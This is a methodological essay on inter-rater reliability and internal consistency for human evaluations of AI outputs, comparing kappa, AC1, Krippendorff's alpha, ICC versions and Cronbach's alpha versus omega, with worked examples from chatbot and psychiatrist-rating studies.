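The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, a task for which the researchers knew every right answer. The researchers combined the results into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings. Two people guessing between two bars will both be wrong as often as they are both right, so the researchers doubled the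 number of shared wrong answers to estimate agreement by luck. They subtracted this from percent agreement and called the remainder true reliability.

True reliability averaged 0.56, compared with 0.60 for AC1 and 0.24 for kappa. In sessions where one answer made up 99 percent of the total, true reliability was still 0.56, but kappa fell to 0.04. Percent agreement was the best predictor of true reliability, although it was too high on average.

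The experiment is good evidence that kappa overstates how much people guess. It does not show that kappa is a poor measure of reliability as classical test theory defines it, which is the share of variance due to real differences. That share falls when the outputs become more alike, but Zhao and colleagues define reliability as the share of agreement that is not luck, which need not fall. Percent agreement also had an advantage in the comparison, because the team calculated true reliability from it.

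So the two camps are partly answering different questions. AC1 is closer to an estimate of how often raters agree for reasons other than chance, and kappa is closer to an estimate of how well they separate harmful answers from safe ones in this sample. The second question matters more to a team that wants to find rare harmful answers. In the example, the chatbot's rate of harm is 2 percent if both raters must flag an answer and 12 percent if one flag is enough. Neither the AC1 of 0.89 nor the 90 percent agreement shows this sixfold difference.

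Percent agreement can be high when Krippendorff's alpha is low. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had three people check each of 924 chatbot messages for human-like behaviours. Of the 13 behaviours, explicit references to a relationship between the chatbot and the user had the highest percent agreement, at 95.57 percent, but the lowest alpha, at 0.101. Claims to a personal history had the highest alpha, at 0.616, with a lower percent agreement of 87.45 percent.

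Ibrahim and colleagues attribute such gaps to the rarity of most behaviours. Their two figures imply that raters marked the relationship references as present in only about 2.5 percent of ratings. When one rater saw such a reference, a second rater agreed only about one time in eight. The low coefficient is therefore a useful warning about these ratings, and rarity alone does not explain it away.

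Whether agreement on the common label deserves credit depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give the example of an engineer who inspects an aircraft and correctly leaves nearly every box on a defect checklist unticked. Confirming that there is no defect is part of the job. But if raters are naming the animals they see in an ambiguous drawing, adding twenty irrelevant animals to the list raises agreement without improving the ratings. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting percent agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. They also suggest looking at agreement on presence and absence separately.

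Some teams now prefer Gwet's coefficients. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports AC2, the weighted form of AC1, in the main text and leaves kappa to an appendix because one rating dominated. *PrivDev* uses AC2 rather than Krippendorff's alpha to decide whether its ratings pass a reliability test. When one rating dominates, AC2 is usually the easier test to pass, so readers should want to see kappa or alpha as well.

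Another weakness of kappa, which Krippendorff's alpha avoids, is that it can rise when one rater is systematically stricter than the other. Suppose all ten disagreements in the second sample went the same way, so that rater A flagged 12 answers and rater B only 2. This systematic difference is arguably worse, yet kappa rises slightly, from 0.23 to 0.26. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own proportions, and different proportions lower it. Krippendorff's alpha pools the ratings, so it stays at 0.24.

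### Numerical scores and the intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from real differences between outputs. It has no allowance for lucky agreement. Instead, it divides each score into parts:

score = overall mean + effect of the output + effect of the rater + remaining error

The effect of the rater is a general tendency to score high or low. Whether it counts as error depends on the version of the ICC. Writing V for variance, the two versions for a single rater are:

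consistency = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(error)]

absolute agreement = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(raters) + V(error)]

Different agreement coefficients can correctly give very different values for the same scores. Suppose rater A gives four answers scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B always scores one point lower, giving 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gap between the raters is constant, so consistency is 1.00. The variance between answers is 1.67, the variance between raters is 0.5 and there is no other error, so absolute agreement is 1.67 / 2.17 = 0.77. Unweighted kappa is −0.23 because the raters never give the same answer the same score.

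Consistency is enough if the team wants to compare two versions of a chatbot and both raters score every answer. Rater B scores both versions one point lower than rater A does, so the difference between the versions stays the same. *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, an experiment on learning, similarly argues that absolute agreement is needlessly strict for scoring exam answers when the aim is to compare group averages. Absolute agreement matters if rater A scores only the new version and rater B only the old one, because the new version then gets a one-point advantage from the raters alone. It also matters if the team will release a chatbot only when its average reaches 4.

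The ICC can describe either one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. Averaging reduces error, so for k raters the formulas divide V(raters) and V(error) by k. In the example, absolute agreement rises from 0.77 for one rater to 0.87 for the average of two. The higher figure is right only if the results use the average. If three people score a trial batch and then split the remaining outputs so that each gets one rater, the single-rater figure applies to most of the data.

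James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for NLP, sets out the standard notation. The second number or letter in the brackets shows whether the figure is for a single rater (1) or for the average of k. The first number shows the design:

- ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k) are for studies in which each output has a different random set of raters.
- ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) are for studies in which the same raters score everything and stand for a larger population of raters. They measure absolute agreement.
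- ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) are for studies in which these particular raters are the only ones of interest. They measure consistency.

A paper that reports "ICC = 0.80" without these details could be describing good individual raters or the average of a dozen poor ones.

### Diverging coefficients in one evaluation

*PsyEvo* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that seem contradictory unless the reader knows what each one describes. The paper evaluates a counselling agent, also called PsyEvo, built on a language model. Three experts with backgrounds in psychology compared the agent with two rival systems on 25 simulated cases, without knowing which system was which. They read three sessions per case and gave scores from 1 to 5.

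| Quality rated | PsyEvo | PsychAgent | CPsyCounX | Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 4.53 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 0.317 (0.204 to 0.455) |
| Empathy accuracy | 3.89 | 3.49 | 2.76 | 0.035 (−0.131 to 0.171) |
| Empathy quality | 3.73 | 3.22 | 2.64 | 0.153 (−0.040 to 0.337) |
| Interaction | 4.11 | 3.47 | 2.49 | 0.106 (−0.057 to 0.239) |
| Intervention | 4.13 | 3.67 | 2.84 | 0.350 (0.115 to 0.585) |
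| Client improvement | 4.20 | 3.13 | 2.47 | 0.084 (−0.150 to 0.235) |

The ICC's interval includes zero for four of the six qualities, but the ICC for the composite of all six is 0.580, with an interval from 0.398 to 0.690. A reader who saw only the composite ICC would think the ratings were moderately reliable.

Much of the gap arises because Krippendorff's alpha describes individual ratings, while this ICC describes the average of three raters. Converted to a single rater, 0.580 becomes about 0.32, which is within the range of the six separate coefficients. Combining six qualities also evens out some of the errors in each. The ICC is therefore relevant to the overall scores of 4.10, 3.58 and 2.95, but it does not support a claim that PsyEvo recognises emotions more accurately than its rivals.

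The ranking could be right even where the coefficients are low. On client improvement, PsyEvo leads by more than a point, although Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.084. All three experts may have preferred PsyEvo but used different parts of the scale, or one expert may have produced most of the lead. Distinguishing these possibilities would require separate comparisons for each rater, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the study as a small pilot and its averages as descriptive, which seems right.

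### Cut-offs and where they came from

Many papers translate a coefficient into a word, usually with the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0 are poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

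The other common rule, from Krippendorff, requires at least 0.80 and allows only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 figure to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He observed there that correlations between two coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.80. Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996, assuming that kappa would behave much like Krippendorff's alpha, and it became a general standard for language data.

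The two scales can give the same coefficient different labels. Ibrahim and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.616 for claims to a personal history, which is "poor" on the scale they used, where everything under 0.67 is poor, but "substantial" on Landis and Koch's. The choice of coefficient affects the label just as much. In the chatbot sample, the kappa of 0.23 would be "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and the AC1 of 0.89 "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke argue against applying these labels to AC1, since the scale was meant for kappa.

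A more basic objection is that no single number can show whether disagreement will damage a particular conclusion. Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated this by simulating data with known correct labels, adding rater errors and training a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network still learned the real pattern at very low values of kappa. When raters overused one label, the network also learned that habit, and its test scores overstated its true performance. If the real pattern was weak, this could happen even when kappa was above 0.80.

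Their simulation concerned training data, but the same point applies to evaluations. Random errors by raters mostly make a comparison between two chatbots less precise, while a shared bias, such as the preference for long sentences described earlier, would distort the result.

Fixed thresholds have the advantage that a team cannot move them after seeing its results, but so does a threshold set in advance for the study's own purpose. James also cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to judge a coefficient against what repeated rounds of rating achieve on the same task, instead of a universal standard. This is sensible for subjective tasks, where raters may disagree for good reasons.

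### Choosing a coefficient and reporting its precision

James recommends matching the coefficient to the type of rating, the number of raters and any missing data. The main choices for AI outputs are:

| Ratings | Coefficient | What it counts as chance or error |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered labels, two raters | Cohen's kappa | Agreement if raters kept their own label proportions but ignored the content |
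| Unordered labels, three or more raters, equal numbers of ratings | Fleiss' kappa | The same, with proportions pooled over raters |
| Ordered scores, two raters | Weighted kappa | The same as Cohen's kappa, with larger gaps counting for more |
| Any of these, or numbers, with ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha | The difference between ratings drawn at random from the pool |
| Labels, one of them rare | Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa | Lucky agreement on outputs where raters guess |
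| Numerical scores | ICC | Remaining error and, for absolute agreement, differences in strictness |

Krippendorff's alpha uses pooled proportions, so for two raters who label every output it is closely related to Scott's pi, not mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa as James claims in the guide. James also rates alpha as only moderately sensitive to rare labels and kappa as highly sensitive, but the two fall together in the chatbot example, so switching from kappa to alpha will not solve the problem of rare labels. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) consider Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha the most flexible choices for unordered labels.

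James also urges researchers to report confidence intervals. With the usual large-sample formula, the kappa of 0.80 in the balanced sample has a 95 percent interval from about 0.68 to 0.92. The kappa of 0.23 in the other sample has an interval from about −0.09 to 0.56, so the raters' agreement could be no better than chance or moderately good. Both samples contain 100 answers, but the second has only 12 that anyone flagged.

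Adding more safe answers hardly improves the precision of kappa. If both raters marked another 900 answers as safe, its standard error would fall only from 0.165 to 0.159. According to AgreeStat, a website that promotes AC1, some patterns of ratings from two raters leave the standard error of kappa above 0.3 however many subjects a study includes. The site treats this as a reason to use AC1, but it is at least as good a reason to collect more harmful answers.

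Small overlap samples make the problem worse. To save money, teams often have two raters both score a few outputs and split the rest. If the overlap is 20 outputs and a rater flags 7 percent on average, that rater has a 23 percent chance of flagging none of the 20. Kappa is then 0 if the other rater flagged any, and undefined otherwise.

The evaluation of geospatial models had this problem. On one attribute, the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models, and kappa was 0.00. On another, they agreed on all 14, and the reported kappa was again 0.00. When raters agree perfectly, kappa is 1, or undefined (zero divided by zero) if every score is the same, so the second 0.00 is presumably a software convention and not an estimate. AC1 was high in both cases, but 14 nearly identical scores cannot show whether the raters would recognise an exception.

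A team can avoid this by adding outputs to the overlap that are probably harmful, based on a keyword filter or an earlier test. Ibrahim and colleagues did something similar when they oversampled messages with rarer behaviours. The overlap will then contain enough harmful answers to show whether the raters can recognise them. However, the coefficient describes this enriched sample and will usually be higher than one from everyday use, so the paper should state how the team chose the outputs.

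## When disagreement between raters is error and when it is information

When raters disagree, researchers often conclude that the ratings are bad. They seldom spell out the reasoning, but it runs roughly like this:

- There is one right judgement of each output.
- Raters who understand the task and pay attention will reach it.
- So if two raters disagree, at least one of them misunderstood the task or was careless.

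The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Suppose raters judge three kinds of chatbot output: factual claims, jokes about a religious group, and advice to people who say they are thinking about suicide.

| Question to the raters | Is there one right judgement? | Would careful raters reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth true? | Yes | Yes, apart from slips |
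| Is the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures true? | Yes | Only if they know some medicine |
| Does the joke offend you? | No, each rater has their own | Each can reach their own |
| Will the advice lead this person to seek help? | Yes, but nobody knows it yet | No |
| Must the chatbot say that it is not a professional? | Disputed | No |

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the two factual claims and uses them to distinguish momentary slips from lasting differences between raters. The argument nearly works for these claims, because disagreement about them does mean that somebody is wrong. But a careful rater may be wrong about vitamin D simply for lack of medical training, and would need help from a doctor rather than more care.

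Two people who disagree about whether a joke offends them can both be correct, because each is reporting their own reaction. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) describes phrases that some groups accept and others find offensive. But if the question is whether the joke contains a slur on our list, there is a right answer.

The advice raises questions of both fact and value. Raters can only guess whether it will help, and if their guesses differ, some of them are wrong. Whether a chatbot must disclaim professional status is partly a matter of values. A single score for "quality of advice" combines the two questions, so readers can't tell from it which one the raters disagreed about.

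### Correlation alongside agreement

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations of generated text. Only 24 reported agreement, and the figures were mostly low. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.62 in the five papers that used it, so following Krippendorff's own rule would mean discarding much of this data. Amidei and colleagues think that would be a mistake, because people legitimately differ in how they interpret language and judge its quality. They propose reporting correlation alongside agreement, to show whether one judge's scores predict another's.

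A good example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, but the correlation was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second gave systematically higher scores than the first, and the third higher than the second. They ranked the descriptions in much the same order but differed in strictness.

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a correlation coefficient, can overstate agreement between judges because it compares outputs two at a time and ignores every pair that either judge scored equally. Suppose two judges mark ten questions as fluent or not fluent. One rejects a single question and the other rejects five, including that one. They disagree on four of the ten questions and Cohen's kappa is 0.20, but gamma is a perfect 1 because the judges never rank two questions in opposite orders. In a pilot study by Amidei and colleagues, which also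 used ten questions and a yes/no scale, three native speakers had a perfect gamma for fluency but a kappa below 0.4.

Correlation can show that raters who disagree are still judging consistently, but only when they disagree because one is stricter than another. If one rater objects to jokes about religion and another to jokes about disability, their scores may not correlate at all, yet both may be sincere and consistent. Amidei and colleagues recommend checks beyond correlation, such as having raters score the same texts again later.

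### Raters' perspectives as data

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, reserves the word "error" for things like slips of attention and calls plausible differences "human label variation", since "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. The evidence comes partly from natural language inference, a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Plank cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of the data, even though the task seems to be a matter of logic. Plank wants researchers to publish each rater's labels instead of one "gold" label per text.

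Researchers who treat disagreement between raters as data call their approach perspectivism. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that "bias" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A rater whose scores are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense but need not be prejudiced. For example, a rater who belongs to the group that a joke is about may understand it better than the other raters do, in which case the average score is the one to doubt.

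Raters' backgrounds explain only part of their disagreement. The same paper cites studies of hate speech in which race helped predict ratings but gender and education did not, and others in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation each predicted little. Features of the text may not explain much either. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) found that formal sentence structure accounted for only a few percent of the variation in one set of inference data.

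This is awkward for perspectivists, because unexplained variation may reflect a perspective nobody has identified, or it may be noise. Low agreement is consistent with both.

### Careless raters and unclear instructions

Carelessness and vague instructions produce some of the disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI answers. They disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. That supports Plank, but a team that treated every rating as a valid perspective would still keep many mistakes.

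Removing the raters who agree least with the others is a poor way to exclude careless raters. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the careless raters. In one, 123 people had rated the same 350 examples for harmful language, and 19 of the raters were careless. Most careless raters had score patterns much like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, and a rater who always picks the most common answer can agree with others fairly well. Filters based on agreement therefore often removed sincere dissenters instead. Once a filter had removed more than about 5 percent of raters, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters.

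To tell error from informative disagreement, a team needs evidence besides agreement. It can include a few outputs that no reasonable person could disagree about and see which raters get them wrong. It can also ask raters for their reasons, as Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did for *VariErr NLI*. Four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who wrote it.

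The raters rejected 11 percent of their own explanations. After the team dropped these, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, but many pairs still had more than one label that raters stood by. Other pairs were left with only one label. In one of these, raters judged whether a statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each implied that they can cost as much as $5. One rater had said yes and another had seen a contradiction, but both later rejected their own explanations. The other two stood by their explanation that the text gives no maximum.

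When the team instead kept only explanations that most of the other raters accepted, alpha reached 0.69, but discarding labels that other raters reject is bound to raise agreement. In the self-check, raters saw one another's explanations before judging their own, so some may have been talked out of a defensible view. Still, the self-check gives a reason for calling a label an error that doesn't depend on how many raters disagree with it.

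If ambiguous instructions lead raters to answer different questions, each rater will be consistent and can give a good reason, so checking consistency or reasons won't reveal the problem. The team has to rewrite the instructions and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

All these problems appear in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists scored 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health, on topics from suicidal thoughts to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They trained together for 90 minutes, with practice ratings, and then separately scored the answers on eight qualities from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each one.

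| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean score: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
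| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

No quality reached a coefficient of 0.60, which the team counts as good, even for the average of all three raters. This is partly due to the answers themselves, because most harm scores are near the top of the scale and coefficients fall when the answers are nearly all alike.

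Jafari and colleagues also report that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous topics. The psychiatrists' scores differed by an average of 0.598 points on answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.461 on answers about ADHD, though they differed slightly more on answers about hallucinations, at 0.602. The pattern is plausible, but the difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is only 0.137 points (95 percent interval 0.024 to 0.256). ADHD also had the least disagreement of ten topics, so if the team chose this comparison after seeing the results, the evidence for a real difference is weaker than the interval suggests.

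Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. This is true of the score levels, since C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4. But a negative alpha does not mean that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, though neither had ranked anything. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the scores did tend to rise and fall together a little.

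Rater C gave 92 percent of the answers a 2. Later interviews make it very unlikely that this was carelessness, though the scores alone look like those of a rater who clicks the same option every time. C wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few answers did. Rater A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy.

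The team attributes the disagreement to a clash between clinical philosophies, with A putting safety first, B caring most about whether the person will seek help, and C attending to cultural context. The interviews support the idea that each psychiatrist applied a considered standard. But there is a simpler explanation for the disagreement about boundaries, which is that each level in the scoring guide joins two conditions. Level 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". Level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. An answer that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither. C apparently scored such answers by the missing disclaimer and A by the referral. Scoring the two conditions separately would have removed at least some of this disagreement, and any that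 remained would have been better evidence of a conflict over values.

The harm scores are also a problem for the team's account. Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores to mean that C saw more danger in the answers, and they present this as part of a coherent, demanding outlook. But their own guide defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, so high scores would mean that C saw less danger in the answers than the other raters did and found them poor only in other respects.

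Even without these difficulties, three raters could not show that schools of thought cause the disagreement. Each school had only one rater, so its effect cannot be separated from that person's habits. The interviews also took place after the ratings, when people can easily find principles to fit what they have already done. The team suggests that future experts declare their approach before they start. With several psychiatrists for each approach, researchers could then check whether those who share an approach agree more with each other than with the rest. Each psychiatrist should also score some answers twice, which Jafari and colleagues acknowledge nobody did in this study.

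Three raters are enough to show that qualified psychiatrists can differ this much after training together, which the team calls an existence proof. The study cannot show how common each view is in the profession, or that another three psychiatrists would differ as much.

### Agreement in the coding of interviews

HCI researchers have a similar dispute about interviews. They "code" the transcripts by attaching short descriptions to passages, and reviewers often ask whether a second coder agreed. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, examined 251 papers from two leading conferences and found agreement figures in 32. More than half described a process for reaching agreement, such as meetings to discuss the codes.

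"Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research" (2019) argues that reporting a measure of agreement makes sense when several coders split up the data, when the codes exist in advance, or when the paper reports counts. Suppose a team interviews twelve users of a writing assistant and reports that eight distrusted it. That number depends on what the coder counted as distrust, so a second coder should check it. But if the team is still developing an idea, such as that users treat the assistant like a junior colleague, the codes are only working notes. Two researchers may read a passage differently and learn something from the difference. Pressure to agree can then do harm, particularly if it excludes a reading that reflects the experience of a marginal group.

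McDonald and colleagues are less convincing when they exempt simple yes/no coding from needing a second coder. They calculated no agreement figure when they recorded what the 251 papers they studied reported. Yet the coders in Mei and colleagues' survey, who answered similar yes/no questions, disagreed with the lead authors fairly often. Even when the task is as simple as looking for a sentence in a paper, coders can easily miss it.

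The guidelines have not settled the matter. *Performing Rigor* (McDonald and Seberger, 2026) examined 919 publications that cite the guidelines and found that demands for coding and agreement persist alongside commitments to interpretation. McDonald and Seberger criticise "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" and would prefer that researchers explain how they arrived at their understanding. This is good advice for the idea about the junior colleague, but a reader would still not know whether five or eight users distrusted the assistant.

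### What majority vote, averaging and discussion discard

Most teams need one score per output, and every way of combining ratings into one score loses information. A majority vote discards the size of the minority, so a joke that three of five raters find harmless gets the same label as one that all five find harmless. When the minority is usually the same people, the loss is also unfair to them. The perspectivists cite a finding by Prabhakaran and colleagues that combined labels agree disproportionately with white raters.

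Averaging scores gives minority views some weight but hides how divided the raters are. Scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have the same mean as four scores of 3. This may matter little when raters are estimating a fact, such as whether advice will lead someone to seek help, because independent errors partly cancel out. Averaging is harder to defend when raters differ in their values. If psychiatrist A gives a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives a 2, the average of 3 reflects a standard that neither holds.

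Having raters discuss items until they agree discards their independent first judgements, unless the team saves them. Discussion works well for factual errors, since one rater may know something the others have missed. On questions of taste or value, the others may give in to the most senior or stubborn rater, and the record will show perfect agreement.

Teams can avoid most of these losses by keeping every individual rating and reporting the spread of scores. They still have to decide what to do with answers that divide raters. Jafari and colleagues suggest sending these to a person for review, which is sensible for advice about suicide but expensive if raters disagree on a third of all outputs.

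## Internal consistency, from split halves to Cronbach's alpha and omega

Only the user can report how much they trust a writing assistant, so a team can't check trust scores by comparing raters, as it could if three people had rated the same output. It can instead compare each user's answers to different items in the questionnaire. If all ten items measure trust, users who agree strongly with one should tend to agree with the rest.

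### Splitting a questionnaire in half

The simplest comparison treats one questionnaire as two short ones. The team adds up each user's answers to the odd-numbered items, does the same for the even-numbered items, and correlates the two sums across the forty users. Suppose the correlation, r, is 0.74. That is the reliability of a five-item questionnaire, and the full one has ten. Spearman and Brown each published the correction in 1910:

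split-half reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Here it gives 1.48 / 1.74 = 0.85.

The formula follows from how variances add. If each half has a variance of 1, r of that is true variance and 1 − r is error. Both halves contain the same true score, so adding them doubles it and multiplies its variance by four, to 4r. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2(1 − r). The true share of the total variance is 4r / (4r + 2(1 − r)), which simplifies to 2r / (1 + r).

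A split-half estimate depends on how the items are divided. Ten items can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and each may give a different estimate. Comparing the first half with the second is usually a poor choice because users may be tired by the end.

### Averaging over every split

Cronbach's alpha removes the arbitrary choice by averaging over all the splits. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, explains that this is exactly true only for a version of split-half reliability by Flanagan and Rulon, which allows the halves to differ in spread:

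split-half reliability = 4 × covariance between the halves / variance of the total score

Covariance measures how far two scores vary together, in their original units. The variance of the total is the same for every split, so only the covariance between the halves needs averaging. With k items, any given pair lands in opposite halves in k / 2(k − 1) of the splits, or five out of nine when k is 10. The average covariance between the halves is therefore that fraction of the sum over all pairs of items. The total variance equals the item variances plus twice that same sum, and substituting gives the usual formula:

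Cronbach's alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total score)

If each of the ten trust items has a variance of 1 and the total score has a variance of 42.6, alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 10/42.6) = 0.85. When items differ in variance, averaging the Spearman-Brown estimates gives a slightly higher number than alpha.

A standardised version uses only the average correlation between items, r:

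standardised alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Standardized alpha suits a team that rescales every item to the same variance before summing the answers. A team that sums the raw answers should report raw alpha, because items with higher variance then count for more in the total.

### Long questionnaires and unrelated blocks

With an average item correlation of 0.5, three items give an alpha of 0.75, six give 0.86 and twelve give 0.92. The increase reflects a real gain in precision, because odd readings of particular items even out in a longer questionnaire. But a high alpha is not evidence that the items belong together. An alpha of 0.80 requires an average correlation of 0.57 with three items but, as Cortina points out, only 0.28 with ten. With forty items, 0.09 is enough.

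Suppose a twelve-item "trust" questionnaire contains six items about how accurate the assistant is and six about how pleasant it is to use. Items correlate at 0.6 within each block and at 0 between blocks. Only 30 of the 66 pairs are within a block, so the average correlation is 0.27. Alpha is nevertheless 0.82. The separate splits explain how that happens:

| Items from the two blocks in each half | Number of splits | Split-half reliability |
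|---|---|---|
| Six and none | 1 | 0 |
| Five and one | 36 | 0.50 |
| Four and two | 225 | 0.80 |
| Three and three | 200 | 0.90 |
| All splits (average) | 462 | 0.82 |

If the questionnaire lists one block after the other, an odd-even split puts three items from each block in each half and gives a coefficient of 0.90. Of the 462 possible splits, only the one that puts each block in its own half shows that the blocks are unrelated.

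The figure of 0.90 correctly predicts how well these totals would match the totals from another questionnaire with the same two blocks. But a user who finds the assistant accurate but unpleasant can get the same total as one who finds it pleasant but inaccurate. If an update makes the assistant more pleasant and less accurate, the "trust" score may not change.

Examining the individual correlations would reveal the problem. In one of Cortina's examples, four items all correlate with one another at 0.30, while another four form two pairs, with correlations of 0.70 within pairs and 0.10 across them. Standardised alpha is 0.63 for both sets. Cortina therefore recommends reporting how much the item correlations vary, and using factor analysis to check for separate dimensions before interpreting alpha.

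### Omega and the argument over alpha

Many methodologists would replace alpha. *Thinking thrice about sum scores* lists the conditions under which alpha equals the reliability implied by a factor model: one factor underlies all the items, their errors do not correlate, each item has a linear relation to the factor, and all the items have equal loadings, meaning that they relate to the factor equally strongly. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for developing questionnaires, notes that items rarely contribute equally.

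McDonald's omega drops the requirement of equal loadings. *Best Alternatives to Cronbach's Alpha Reliability in Realistic Conditions* gives the formula for standardised items:

omega = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of unexplained item variances]

An item with a loading of 0.7 has an unexplained variance of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Three such items give an omega of 4.41 / (4.41 + 1.53) = 0.74, and alpha is also 0.74. If the loadings are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, omega rises to 0.77 while alpha falls to 0.71. *Thanks coefficient alpha, we'll take it from here* (2018) says that violated assumptions often make alpha too low, as in this example. Correlated errors can make it too high, for instance when two statements share a confusing phrase.

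Omega total counts everything the items share, including what only a group of them shares, while hierarchical omega counts only the general factor common to all the items. In the twelve-item example, omega total is 0.90 and hierarchical omega is 0, because accuracy and pleasantness have no common factor. The best reason to compute omega is to see this difference, which a single alpha of 0.82 does not show.

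Some researchers still defend alpha. They argue that a conservative estimate is useful, since an alpha of 0.85 means reliability is at least 0.85 if the errors are unrelated. They also point out that omega relies on a factor model, which no real questionnaire fits perfectly.

*To Check or Not to Check?* defends alpha on more fundamental grounds, arguing that it needs no assumption about the number of factors if the items are representative of all the questions that could have been asked. Alpha then estimates how well the scores would generalise to other questions from the same pool. This works in principle, but researchers have to define the pool, which is difficult for trust in AI because studies do not always define it clearly.

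For a questionnaire with one factor and similar loadings, the choice hardly matters. Neither coefficient can detect the effect of a bad morning.

### Two recent scales

System builders rarely report alpha (one of the 39 papers in the SPHERE review did), but it is standard among questionnaire developers. Schrepp (2020) writes that nearly all user experience questionnaires rely on it. Some developers now report omega as well, and *Human and AI Trust* reports both coefficients and a test-retest check.

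The PT-LLM-8 measures how trustworthy people think their main AI chatbot is. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, wrote one item for each of eight qualities, such as accuracy, privacy and fairness. Users answer each item from 0 to 10. Among 752 people in the United Kingdom, alpha was 0.902, with a 95 percent interval from 0.889 to 0.914. Standardised alpha was 0.907, and composite reliability, which is calculated from factor loadings in much the same way as omega, was 0.908. The three coefficients differ by at most 0.006.

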